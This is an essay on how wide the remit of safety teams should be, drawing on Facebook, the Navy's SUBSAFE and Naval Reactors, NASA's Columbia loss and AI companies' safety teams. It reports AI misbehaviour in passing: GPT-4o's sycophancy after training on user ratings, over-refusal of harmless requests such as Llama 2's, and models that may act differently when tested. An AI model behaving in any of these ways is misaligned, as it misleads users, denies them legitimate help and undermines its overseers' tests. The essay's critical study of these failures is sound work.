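Fear of criticism can also lead a company to do too much. Inserra, who joined Meta's content policy staff in 2019, argues that teams assessing legal and public relations risks had incentives to remove more content, and that employees who objected would frustrate the colleagues and managers who controlled promotions. Inserra writes as a free-speech advocate, but this account is compatible with the complaints from integrity staff. A team that manages secondary risk will tend to follow whichever critic can do the company the most harm, and some critics saw Meta's 2025 rule changes as an example of this.

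### When fear of scandal protects people

Power concedes that for firms whose main assets are intangible, such as a trusted name, the primary and secondary risks may be the same. Facebook argued similarly that harmful content was bad for users and advertisers and "ultimately, bad for our business". An airline has an even stronger case, since passengers may avoid it for years after a crash.

But Power is talking about risks to the firm. A company whose reputation is its most valuable asset has good reason to protect it, but harm to the public damages that reputation only if people learn of the harm, blame the company and can punish it.

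When these conditions hold, fear of scandal can lead a company to fund a lot of safety work. By 2021 Facebook said it had spent $13 billion on safety and security and had more than 40,000 people working on it. In June 2020 its analysts warned about QAnon, a conspiracy theory whose followers had already committed murder and attempted kidnappings. They told the company that it would face "intense scrutiny" if misinformation seemed to sway the election, but might face accusations of anti-conservative bias if it acted. In August the company restricted QAnon and removed thousands of groups, pages and accounts. The analysts had raised both violence and bad publicity, so a manager worried about either could have supported the decision.

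Safety funding tends to go to the problem behind the last scandal. After Russian interference in the 2016 election, Facebook invested heavily in countering covert foreign campaigns. But in early 2020 its staff rated the risk from deceptive domestic campaigns as "very high" because the company "was doing nothing to address it". Stop the Steal was domestic, and some of its organisers used multiple or fake accounts to evade bans.

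### Where the two interests part

The two kinds of risk can produce opposite priorities, for example if a company has to choose between a small, visible harm and a rare, severe one.

| | Small, visible harm | Rare, severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected events a year | 10 | 0.01 (one in a century) |
| Harm to the public per event | £10,000 | £200 million |
| **Expected harm to the public a year** | **£100,000** | **£2 million** |
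| Chance that outsiders trace an event to the company | 90% | 10% |
| Company's loss if they do | £50,000 | £100 million |
| **Company's expected loss a year** | **£450,000** | **£100,000** |

A team that serves the public would put the severe harm first because it is 20 times as large, while one that serves the company's reputation would start with the visible harm because it costs the company four and a half times as much. If outsiders could trace the severe harm 90% of the time, the company's expected loss from it would rise to £900,000 a year, and both teams would put it first.

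The gap is wider for rare events. If a severe event happens about once a century, someone who runs the company for three years has about a 97% chance of leaving before it occurs. BP's refinery managers had a similar reason to neglect explosions.

A long delay between exposure and illness also weakens reputation as a reason to protect workers. By the time an asbestos cancer appears, the employer may have closed and the managers may have retired, so the disease is unlikely ever to embarrass them.

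Some harms are also hard to attribute to anyone, unlike a worker's injury from a machine. Polish political parties told Facebook that the 2018 change had made political debate nastier, and one estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. But politicians insulted each other before Facebook existed, and the company could reply, as it did to similar criticism, that social divisions had been growing for decades.

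People outside Facebook's main markets have the least power to punish it. Haugen told the House January 6th Committee that the company put more resources into keeping the United States safe because the United States could regulate it. A country with weak regulators and few advertisers could suffer more harm and still get fewer safety staff.

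## What did safety functions with a fixed remit gain and lose?

SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, has had the same narrow purpose since 1963, which is to keep seawater out of submarines and make sure that a submarine that floods can get back to the surface.

### The loss of USS Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern United States. All 129 people aboard died, 17 of them civilians. Nobody knows the exact cause, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), given to Congress, describes what the Navy thinks happened.

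*Thresher* had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in a shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. They found that 14% were substandard, which suggests that the submarine had more than 400 substandard joints in total. At least one joint probably failed and flooded the engine room, where the crew could not reach the equipment to stop the water. Salt spray short-circuited electrical components, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew could still have surfaced by blowing compressed air into the ballast tanks, but ice probably blocked the air pipes.

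The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months later and issued its certification rules that December.

### A list of parts and a signature for each

Sullivan, who was in charge of SUBSAFE's technical requirements, told Congress that the programme "does not spread or dilute its focus" beyond watertightness and recovery from flooding. Any help it gives a submarine in completing its mission is a side benefit. Other organisations deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

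The Navy applies this purpose through "boundary books", which list the structures, systems and components on each class of submarine that could let water in or that the crew would need to recover from flooding. A welder or an engineer can look up whether the SUBSAFE rules apply to a job. They would apply to work on a valve on a seawater pipe, for example, but not to work on a galley oven.

Work inside the boundary needs written evidence, such as weld records, test results and the worker's signature. Without it the Navy will not certify the submarine, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". When a shipyard later replaces a certified valve, it has to record that work too, and an independent reviewer checks the record. Crews and shipyards also inspect critical parts at set intervals. If they miss an inspection, the Navy can forbid the submarine to dive.

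Each record concerns a part whose failure could sink the submarine, though there is a lot of paperwork and a busy shipyard worker might call some of it clutter. Auditors look at the parts as well as the records. One kind of audit examines a sample of the work on a single submarine before it goes to sea. Another examines how an organisation works, partly by watching jobs in progress, and covers contractors, shipyards and the Navy's headquarters. BP's auditors, by contrast, mainly verified that management systems existed.

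Three separate groups run the process at headquarters:

- The technical authority sets the requirements and decides on exceptions.
- Programme managers get submarines built and maintained, and answer for cost and schedule.
- The Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office manages SUBSAFE and audits the work.

Any of them can stop a certification until the others have resolved its concern. If a submarine is three weeks late and a weld record is missing, the programme manager can't decide alone that the weld is probably fine.

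NASA studied SUBSAFE for lessons it could apply to human space flight and concluded that the programme was "relatively immune to budget pressures" because the Navy cannot have a submarine without certifying it (NASA, 2002). That protects the certification requirement more than it protects staffing. By 1998 the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which runs SUBSAFE, was losing about 750 engineers a year. It then hired more than 1,000, for a net gain of 300, but Sullivan still worried in 2003 that further cuts would leave too few people to oversee submarine work properly.

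### Who can change the boundary

A steering group of admirals, senior civilians and submarine programme managers defines SUBSAFE's scope and approves or rejects policy changes. The programme's purpose has stayed fixed, but its rules and list of parts have changed. The Navy changed the certification rules 37 times in 11 years before collecting them in a manual in 1974. It later redrew the programme's boundary because submarines had become better at recovering from flooding and the Navy had better control of its materials. The programme also had to adapt to computer-controlled steering on newer submarines.

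These changes pass one of the four tests for justified growth, because a known group with the power to refuse them made the decision. The group isn't perfectly independent, since it includes the programme managers, who would have to pay for a wider boundary.

The office that runs SUBSAFE has a wider remit than the programme. According to NASA's study, it also verifies the safety of deep-diving research vehicles and of the chambers through which divers leave a submarine, where the dangers include explosions and bad air. A programme can therefore keep a narrow purpose while its staff take on other work.

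### The safety record

The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It has lost only one since, USS *Scorpion*, which had no SUBSAFE certificate and sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that SUBSAFE would not have prevented, but NAVSEA stated in 2023 that the submarine sank "for unknown reasons". If the cause is unknown, certification might have prevented the loss.

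The record has held since Sullivan's testimony. In April 2025 NAVSEA repeated that no certified submarine had ever been lost. Three certified submarines, USS *San Francisco*, USS *Hartford* and USS *Connecticut*, suffered serious damage in collisions but returned to port. EB Landing's *Lessons from the Loss of the USS Thresher* (2022), a page for staff of the submarine builder Electric Boat, credits their survival to robust design and good workmanship. Electric Boat has an interest in saying so, but the fact that the submarines survived is some evidence for the claim.

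A certificate can still rest on false evidence. In 2021 a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, pleaded guilty to fraud after decades of falsifying strength tests on steel castings for submarine hulls. SUBSAFE's narrow focus did not prevent this fraud, even though the hull is central to its remit.

The fixed remit did not prevent complacency either. NAVSEA ordered a review of the whole SUBSAFE programme in 1984 and set up an independent audit office in 1985. The auditors found discrepancies inside its boundary, and a number of SUBSAFE components failed. A senior review group then reported "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat the standards as goals instead of requirements.

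### Did the narrow remit cause the improvement?

The average of one loss every three years overstates the danger just before SUBSAFE, because it includes the primitive submarines of the First World War and the 1920s. Between the end of the Second World War and April 1963, the Navy lost three submarines: *Cochino* after a battery fire in 1949, *Stickleback* after a collision in 1958, and *Thresher*. At that rate it would have lost about 11 more by now. It has lost one, which is still far fewer and probably too few to be explained by luck, although the fleet's size and operations have changed.

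We can't tell how much of the difference came from the narrow purpose, because there was no second fleet with the same audits and a wider remit to compare. After *Thresher* the Navy also changed its designs, construction methods, inspections and tests, and started training staff on the disaster. Each year, NAVSEA's submarine staff listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

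SUBSAFE's experience in the 1980s suggests that its narrow remit was not the main reason for its success. Its purpose was the same in 1984 as in 1964, yet discipline had slipped, and the Navy responded with stronger auditing. The narrow remit probably helped to a lesser extent, because it gave auditors a definite list to check and left programme managers little room to argue about what safety required.

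### Naval Reactors and safety without a safety office

The Navy's Naval Reactors organisation manages its nuclear reactors from design to disposal. According to NASA (2003), Naval Reactors has built safety so thoroughly into everyone's work that a separate safety office is "unnecessary". An engineer responsible for a pump is also responsible for its safety. In 2003 the organisation managed 103 reactors and had accumulated more than 5,400 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident.

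This could easily have gone wrong, because the people who want a reactor finished also judge whether it is safe. Several arrangements reduce that conflict:

- The director is a four-star admiral who serves for eight years and, as the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Nuclear Safety at Naval Reactors’ Facilities* (2016) notes, is responsible by law for reactor safety.
- Critical decisions need the agreement of every technical manager concerned as well as the programme manager.
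- The heads of field offices and the main contractors speak privately with the director at least every two weeks.
- If nobody disagrees with a proposal, managers have to look for the objections themselves.
- The main contractors receive a fixed fee, with no bonuses like those BP paid its refinery managers.

Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE both have narrow subjects and good records. Naval Reactors has very wide authority over its subject, while SUBSAFE relies on separate groups to check each other. Their different structures are another reason to doubt that one way of organising safety staff explains success.

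Naval Reactors would be difficult to copy. Its director personally interviews every candidate for an engineering post at headquarters, and the organisation expects engineers to answer for their decisions throughout their careers. A transcript held by the Department of Energy records a Naval Reactors speaker warning a public meeting in 2003 that the organisation's lessons "may not transfer" to organisations with different missions and cultures. A single headquarters still controls the programme, according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' DOE Facilities* (2026).

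### NASA's safety staff and the loss of Columbia

NASA's safety offices got their funding from the programmes they checked. On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

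The Shuttle Program's budget affected how much safety work it could "buy" from a space center's safety staff, so their livelihoods depended on the programme. At the Johnson Space Center, one official represented the center, the programme and NASA headquarters at critical points in the safety process, and was supposed to independently assess his own activities. During *Columbia*'s flight, engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers refused unless the engineers could first show there was a danger. Safety staff attended the relevant meetings but were "largely silent".

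NASA also granted exceptions far more freely than SUBSAFE. The shuttle had 4,222 listed components whose failure could destroy it and kill the crew, and 3,233 of these, about three-quarters, had waivers. NASA had left more than a third of the waivers unreviewed for ten years.

After the *Challenger* disaster in 1986, a presidential commission called for an independent safety office at NASA. NASA created one at headquarters, but safety work elsewhere in the agency still relied on programme money. Congress's auditors criticised this funding arrangement in 1990, and another review found in 1999 that the safety organisation was not independent enough.

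The Columbia board recommended an independent technical authority, which would set the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Stephen Turcotte, a Navy admiral on the board, explained why to reporters: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins" (quoted by Warwick). In its follow-up, NASA listed checks and balances among the themes that applied to the whole agency.

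This evidence concerns capture more than mission creep. Even a shuttle safety team with a single duty would have struggled if the Shuttle Program controlled its budget. The board found that system safety, the study of how a whole vehicle can fail, was "hidden in the other safety disciplines" at headquarters, which is closer to dilution, but it emphasized money and authority far more.

The board chose its models (SUBSAFE, Naval Reactors and the Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the US Air Force) because they had mostly avoided accidents. It did not look for organisations that had the same structure and failed anyway, which weakens the models as evidence. The board reports a failure rate of 2.9% for the Air Force's launches against 14.6% for commercial ones, but the rockets may have differed in ways other than who checked them.

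### What a narrow remit needs

SUBSAFE can ignore most dangers on a submarine because someone else is responsible for them. NASA's 2002 report describes how the Navy divided these responsibilities at the time.

| Hazard | Main responsibility |
|---|---|
| Flooding | Ship design directorate sets the rules, SUBSAFE office checks |
| Reactor accident | Naval Reactors |
| Weapons | Ship design directorate sets the rules, an explosives safety board certifies |
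| Electric shock, steam, batteries and similar | Submarine programme managers and their design teams |

People still get hurt in ways that SUBSAFE does not cover. A sailor was fatally electrocuted aboard a submarine in 2024 (Correll, 2024, *Navy investigating sailor's fatal electrocution aboard submarine*), and diesel exhaust from USS *Nebraska* made 64 sailors ill in 2026 (Ceder, 2026, *64 sailors sickened by diesel exhaust fumes from USS Nebraska*). Anyone who judged submarine safety by SUBSAFE's record alone would miss both incidents. Neither was a failure of SUBSAFE, and neither shows that SUBSAFE should have taken on these hazards.

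Dividing hazards also creates a risk that nobody will study how they combine. *Thresher* probably sank through a chain of failures in its pipes, electrical systems, reactor and air supply. SUBSAFE deals with part of this problem by covering the equipment needed for recovery as well as the parts that keep water out. The Shuttle Program did worse, because by 2001 it no longer required its contractor Boeing to analyse hazards across the whole shuttle, only within each subsystem.

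In AI, others already handle some harms. Companies have lawyers, security engineers and trust and safety staff, and regulators deal with fraud, privacy and child abuse material. An AI safety team could leave those harms to others without abandoning them entirely. But the industry has no equivalent of the Navy's arrangement, in which each major hazard has an owner. A newer harm, such as a user's emotional dependence on a chatbot, may have no obvious owner, so it could go unaddressed if the safety team's remit is narrow.

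A narrow remit also works best when people understand the main hazard well. Water enters a submarine through the hull or through something connected to the sea, and engineers can list those parts and test them under pressure. Nobody can yet make a similar list of the parts of an AI model that might cause a catastrophe. The same abilities that help a chemist design a medicine could help someone make a poison. Unlike a pipe joint, an AI model may also behave differently if it detects a test.

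Some catastrophic AI risks are easier to set boundaries for than others. To prevent model theft, for example, a company can list the machines that store the model and the people who have access, then demand evidence that each safeguard works. For the harder ones, a team could keep the outcome it exists to prevent fixed while revising its list of ways that outcome could happen. SUBSAFE also did this, and its rules changed about once every three and a half months in its first 11 years.

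## How wide should the remit of an AI safety team be?

OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) calls for an "AI Safety Institute" to protect young people who use AI. In 2023 the British and American governments gave the same name to bodies that would test advanced models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. AI companies now use the word "safety" for both kinds of work and for much in between.

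### Who does what in late 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides most of its safety work among separate teams. Anthropic's *Research* describes an Alignment team, which studies the risks of AI models and how to keep future ones helpful and honest, and a Frontier Red Team, which examines what models could do in cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. A third team, Safeguards, enforces the rules on how people may use Claude.

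OpenAI's Safety Systems department covers a wider range of work. The job advertisement *Program Manager, Safety* lists evaluations, safeguards, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and decisions about releases. OpenAI's Preparedness team measures dangerous capabilities and works on safeguards against extreme threats, according to the company's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*.

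| Duty | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Alignment | Safety Systems |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Frontier Red Team | Preparedness |
| Rules on what users may do and models may say | Safeguards | Model Policy |
| Misuse and child protection | Safeguards | Staff who investigate misuse of its products |
| User wellbeing | Safeguards | Model Policy, Safety Engineering |

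OpenAI's Model Policy team, part of Safety Systems, has the most varied remit. The job advertisement *Model Policy Manager* lists the team's main areas as catastrophic risk, mental health, teen safety and "multimodal safety", which covers images and sound as well as text. The manager will have a narrower job, deciding how models should answer chemistry and biology questions that could help either a researcher or someone planning a poisoning. A team with a wide remit can therefore still employ specialists, although OpenAI also wants this one to maintain "agility across topics".

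Google DeepMind belongs to a much larger company and can leave more safety work to other parts of it. Google's Trust and Safety staff enforce the rules on its products. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that Google also moved 90% of the Responsible Innovation Team, an AI ethics group, into Trust and Safety. In April 2025, Google DeepMind's safety researchers sorted the risks of very advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people and systems. They concentrated on misuse and misalignment.

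Ordinary enforcement is now a large operation. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many, according to the January and July editions of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). In the first half of 2026, users appealed against 398,000 bans and Anthropic overturned 42,000. It also sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation cases. About 84% of these came from matching uploads against known images, the method social media companies adopted years earlier.

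These figures don't show how many people do the work, since software can ban an account in a moment. But people still have to build the software, check its mistakes and respond to the police. Anthropic has a separate team for this, so the growth in bans need not take time from its alignment researchers.

### How the word widened

Albergotti writes that for most of the decade before 2024, "AI safety" was a term used informally by a small group worried about catastrophic risks. People who studied biased algorithms or surveillance thought of themselves as working in different fields. After ChatGPT brought AI to the public in late 2022, the term spread to nearly every possible harm. By March 2024 it could cover human extinction, unfair loans and the ethnic mix of people in generated pictures. The American institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills.

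Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Albergotti that academics and trust and safety teams had always defined safety broadly, and that it was the British government that tried in 2023 to narrow the definition to technical problems with future models.

The early technical literature does not fully fit either account. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an influential 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, concerned "unintended and harmful behavior" in real AI systems. One of its running examples was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase. They chose this small harm because the same faults could matter more in powerful systems.

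In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for the broad definition, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or using AI systems. They think many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but in practice treat work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini care about the label "AI safety" because the boundaries of a field affect which papers researchers read, whom they work with, and whom politicians consult as experts. If the term covers only catastrophic risk, a minister who wants advice on AI safety may never hear from someone who studies biased hiring software. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers on social and catastrophic harms to work together more closely, and want people to judge every effort to reduce harm on its merits.

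That is a good argument about a field, but it doesn't settle what one team in a company should do. Their definition covers the energy that models use, the artists whose work companies train on without consent, and the concentration of wealth, and no team could handle all of these well. Judging efforts on their merits could also lead a company to put most of its safety staff on one very severe harm.

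Albergotti argues against a broad remit by asking readers to imagine that OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, also had to prevent discrimination, retrain workers who lost their jobs, check the safety of every product and cut carbon emissions. The comparison is fair, but OSHA largely overlooked the danger at Texas City even though it had none of those extra duties.

### How user wellbeing entered the remit

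On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and praised bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. It said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards it used in training, and that the changes had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it.

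This fault, called sycophancy, is both a wellbeing problem and an alignment problem. OpenAI wanted a helpful model, rewarded a measurable sign of helpfulness, and got a model that was good at producing that sign. Alignment researchers worry about the same failure in much more capable systems.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. OpenAI denied responsibility. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, four of them over suicides.

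In October 2025 OpenAI appointed a council of eight advisers on wellbeing and said that more than 170 clinicians had helped it improve ChatGPT's answers. It also added two subjects to its standard tests for new models: emotional reliance on AI, and mental health emergencies other than suicide. It estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week sent messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. Many of them would have had these thoughts without a chatbot, so this is an estimate of how many people might need help, not of how many ChatGPT harmed.

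Engineers joined the work too. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering* advertises a job building tools for the safety teams, with a focus on mental health and vulnerable users. Engadget's *OpenAI is hiring a new Head of Preparedness* quotes a December 2025 social media post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned models' effect on mental health, which he said the company "saw a preview of in 2025". The post doesn't set anyone's duties, but Altman brought up the subject while hiring for a team that exists for extreme threats and works under a framework that does not track mental health.

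Anthropic made its Safeguards team responsible for responding to users who may be suicidal. The team runs a classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts and shows the user a banner with helplines. Anthropic's job advertisement *Safeguards Analyst, User Well-being* describes a post that will begin with child safety and "may later expand". That expansion would be mission creep unless someone decided which work the analyst would stop doing.

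Companies have hired people to work on these problems but have not solved them. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, an American group, gave the product that rating in October 2026 after it failed in five areas. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found this failure.

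### When the product is the hazard

An AI company can change how its model behaves, or it can add a banner, a helpline or an alert to parents. Retraining a model that flatters people addresses a source of harm, much as hiring another nurse does on a short-staffed ward. Adding a helpline banner is closer to giving the ward's overworked nurses a meditation app, because it leaves the source in place, though the banner may still help someone who was ill before using the model.

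Much of what makes a worker unhappy comes from outside work, and a safety officer can do little about it. Harmful chatbot replies, by contrast, come from the company's own training, and the company can fix them. The Decoder describes a study in which Anthropic's researchers searched about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for exchanges that could impair a user's judgement. In one example, someone in a difficult relationship asks whether their partner is manipulative. If Claude agrees without asking anything further, it could distort the person's view of the relationship.

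Wellbeing therefore belongs in an AI safety team's remit more than yoga belongs in a factory safety team's. It meets the harm test, although courts and researchers have yet to establish how often chatbots cause the harm. It meets the skill test where the work is training and testing models. Engineers lack the clinical knowledge needed to recognise from a few typed messages that a teenager is in danger, so OpenAI was right to bring in clinicians for that work.

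Fixing the product also involves a trade-off that a safety team can't settle alone. In December 2025 Anthropic had its models continue real conversations in which an earlier version might have been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 37% of the time. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, and testers sometimes found this excessive. Anthropic thinks warmth and honesty conflict here. A company that earns money when people return to its chatbot has a reason to prefer warmth.

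### Persuasion leaves OpenAI's list and comes back on another

OpenAI's frontier safety framework is a policy that names the severe AI risks the company tracks and what it will do when its models reach set levels of capability. The first version, from 2023, tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the number to three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

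OpenAI said it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through the Model Spec (its rules for how models behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The duty still had an owner, unlike many dropped duties, but it lost some force. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a medium risk. Once OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, no result on a persuasion test could stop a release under that rule. Fortune found safety experts split over the new version of the framework as a whole, with some praising its clearer categories.

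Persuasion has since returned in another document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and European rules. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four risk categories and gives election interference as an example. It sets out three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release will work better than tests before it. Manipulation is now formally part of the remit, but the tests that could hold back a model mostly concern other risks.

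Anthropic also has two lists of risks. According to Anthropic (2026), its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Its compliance framework adds cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind did the opposite of OpenAI and added harmful manipulation to its own voluntary framework in September 2025.

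OpenAI may change its list again. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after a model called Astra came close to the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. When OpenAI decided in September that Astra had reached that level, the company's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

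### From "Safety" to "Security" and "Standards"

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. At the same time, the institute took on other present harms through a new criminal misuse team, which would work on problems such as AI-generated images of child abuse.

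In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre was to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre still tests models for Anthropic.

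These cases partly support a warning in Albergotti's article. Someone at a 2024 meeting of White House advisers feared that mixing content moderation with work on biological weapons would make "AI safety" sound like "woke AI" to conservatives. Lutnick's complaint about censorship closely resembles the reaction that person feared. But a narrow remit didn't keep the word "safety" in the British institute's name. That institute had always concentrated on advanced models, to Nelson's annoyance, and it lost the word four months before the American one did.

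### Needless refusals and brand safety

Brand safety began as an advertising term for keeping a company's name away from embarrassing content. For an AI company, the embarrassing content may come from its own model. Some of it also hurts people, as when a chatbot abuses a user, but some of it does little harm, such as a rude limerick about a fictional character.

A model trained to avoid embarrassment can refuse harmless requests. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe questions that resembled dangerous ones, such as how to "kill", or stop, a Python process. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. Avoiding one embarrassment can also produce another. In early 2024 Gemini, which Google had tuned to show a range of people, drew America's founding fathers as Black.

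Newer models can do much better. In Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm, Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of harmless requests and responded appropriately to 98.6% of those that involved clear risk. Anthropic wrote the questions itself, and the tests didn't measure refusals in other subjects, such as chemistry or security. But the results show that a model can answer carefully on a sensitive subject without refusing many harmless requests.

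OpenAI has since chosen to accept more refusals in one area. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that from late 2026 ChatGPT will stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even when the question looks harmless. It will refuse to reconstruct past mass attacks for users of any age, whatever their reason and even if the details are elsewhere online.

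Suppose teenagers ask a chatbot a million questions about locks and weapons in a month, and 20 of these come from someone planning violence. A rule that blocks 90% of the questions will stop 18 of the dangerous ones and about 900,000 harmless ones. If answers to those 18 would have given real help, many people would accept blocking the harmless questions too. The rule prevents much less harm if the same answers are in any library.

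OpenAI's rule on past attacks covers details that anyone can find, so it can't work mainly by keeping information secret. It might still keep a chatbot from reinforcing someone's fixation on a killer, and OpenAI will also let ChatGPT end conversations that show such a fixation. The rule would also protect the company from bad publicity about what ChatGPT told the next attacker. Either motive could produce the same rule. OpenAI plans to publish a report on its violence prevention in early 2027. If it includes figures on what happened after a refusal or a referral to the police, they would help to distinguish the two motives. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026.

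### The case for a wide remit

Fraud, child abuse and damage to people's wellbeing are harms we can already see. A company would have trouble defending itself, in court and elsewhere, if it told a bereaved family that its safety staff dealt only with future catastrophes.

Some methods also work for both present and future harms. To measure sycophancy, Anthropic has one Claude model play a user across dozens of exchanges with the model under test. Another model grades the transcript, and people check a sample of the grades. Researchers use the same kind of audit to look for deception and attempts to gain power. OpenAI also learned something about training rewards from the GPT-4o update that it might not have learned from a purely theoretical study.

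A wide remit may also win more political support. Nelson argued that young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and surveillance of workers all had some backing from both American parties. Schulte and colleagues made the same argument for expanding occupational health, and it has the same weakness here. Voters who want chatbots to be safe for children may pay for child safety and leave the biosecurity budget as it was.

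### The case for a narrow one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about human extinction from AI, told Albergotti that preventing extinction and making bank loans fair need different names because they are different problems. He also suspected that some people were broadening the term "AI safety" to end work on extinction. Albergotti gives no evidence for that motive, and the broadening has simpler explanations, such as hundreds of millions of new users. Yudkowsky's practical point that the problems are different still holds without that claim about motive.

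The width of a safety team's remit matters most for staff with rare knowledge. Few people can judge where legitimate research on a virus ends and help for an attacker begins. If the person in OpenAI's Model Policy job spent two days a week on teen safety, the company would lose 40% of their time for such judgements and get mediocre advice on teenagers in return.

A wide remit also makes it easier to mistake a polite model for a safe one, much as BP's managers took falling injury rates as evidence that their refineries were safe. Even for a single type of harm, a model's first answer is a poor guide to how it behaves in longer conversations. Anthropic's older Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. It did so in only 56% of scenarios involving longer conversations, and 36% of the time when it had to continue a conversation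 that had already gone wrong. Opus 4.5 scored only slightly higher on single messages, but reached 86% in longer conversations and 91% when continuing ones that had gone wrong.

Good manners and catastrophic risk are even less closely related. A model that refuses every request for an offensive joke can still write code with a hidden flaw or help a user break into a power company's network. If a chief executive receives one combined safety score, thousands of polite answers can hide a bad result on either of these dangers.

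### Wide function, narrow teams

Most arguments for a broad remit concern what a company should take responsibility for, while most arguments for a narrow one concern what one person or team can do well. A company can accept both by having a broad safety function made up of teams with narrow remits. User wellbeing would have its own clinicians, engineers and tests. The people who work on biological weapons or loss of control would share tools with that team but would not cover its shifts on teen safety. Anthropic's division between Safeguards and its research teams comes fairly close to this. Bias would go to people who can measure it, and mildly rude output would go to the team responsible for the brand.

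Separate safety teams cost more, and they still report to the same executive. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who is also responsible for research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026). She may have to deal with a lawsuit over a teenager's death and a warning about a model's hacking skills in the same week, and hiring more specialists would not give her more time for either.

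## Have AI safety teams been diluted, captured or dissolved?

Since May 2024 OpenAI has closed three teams that journalists have described as safety teams, and it denies a report that it closed a fourth in July 2026. A closure weakens safety only if the work stops, or if the people who continue it have less influence than before. So we need to know what each team did, where its staff went and who took over its leader's authority.

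### The teams OpenAI closed

OpenAI founded its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. The company said it would integrate the work more deeply into its other research. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, cites a Fortune report that Superalignment never received the computing power OpenAI had promised.

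Other researchers were leaving too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in April 2024, estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. By August about 16 remained. He told Fortune (2024) that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "sort of individually giving up".

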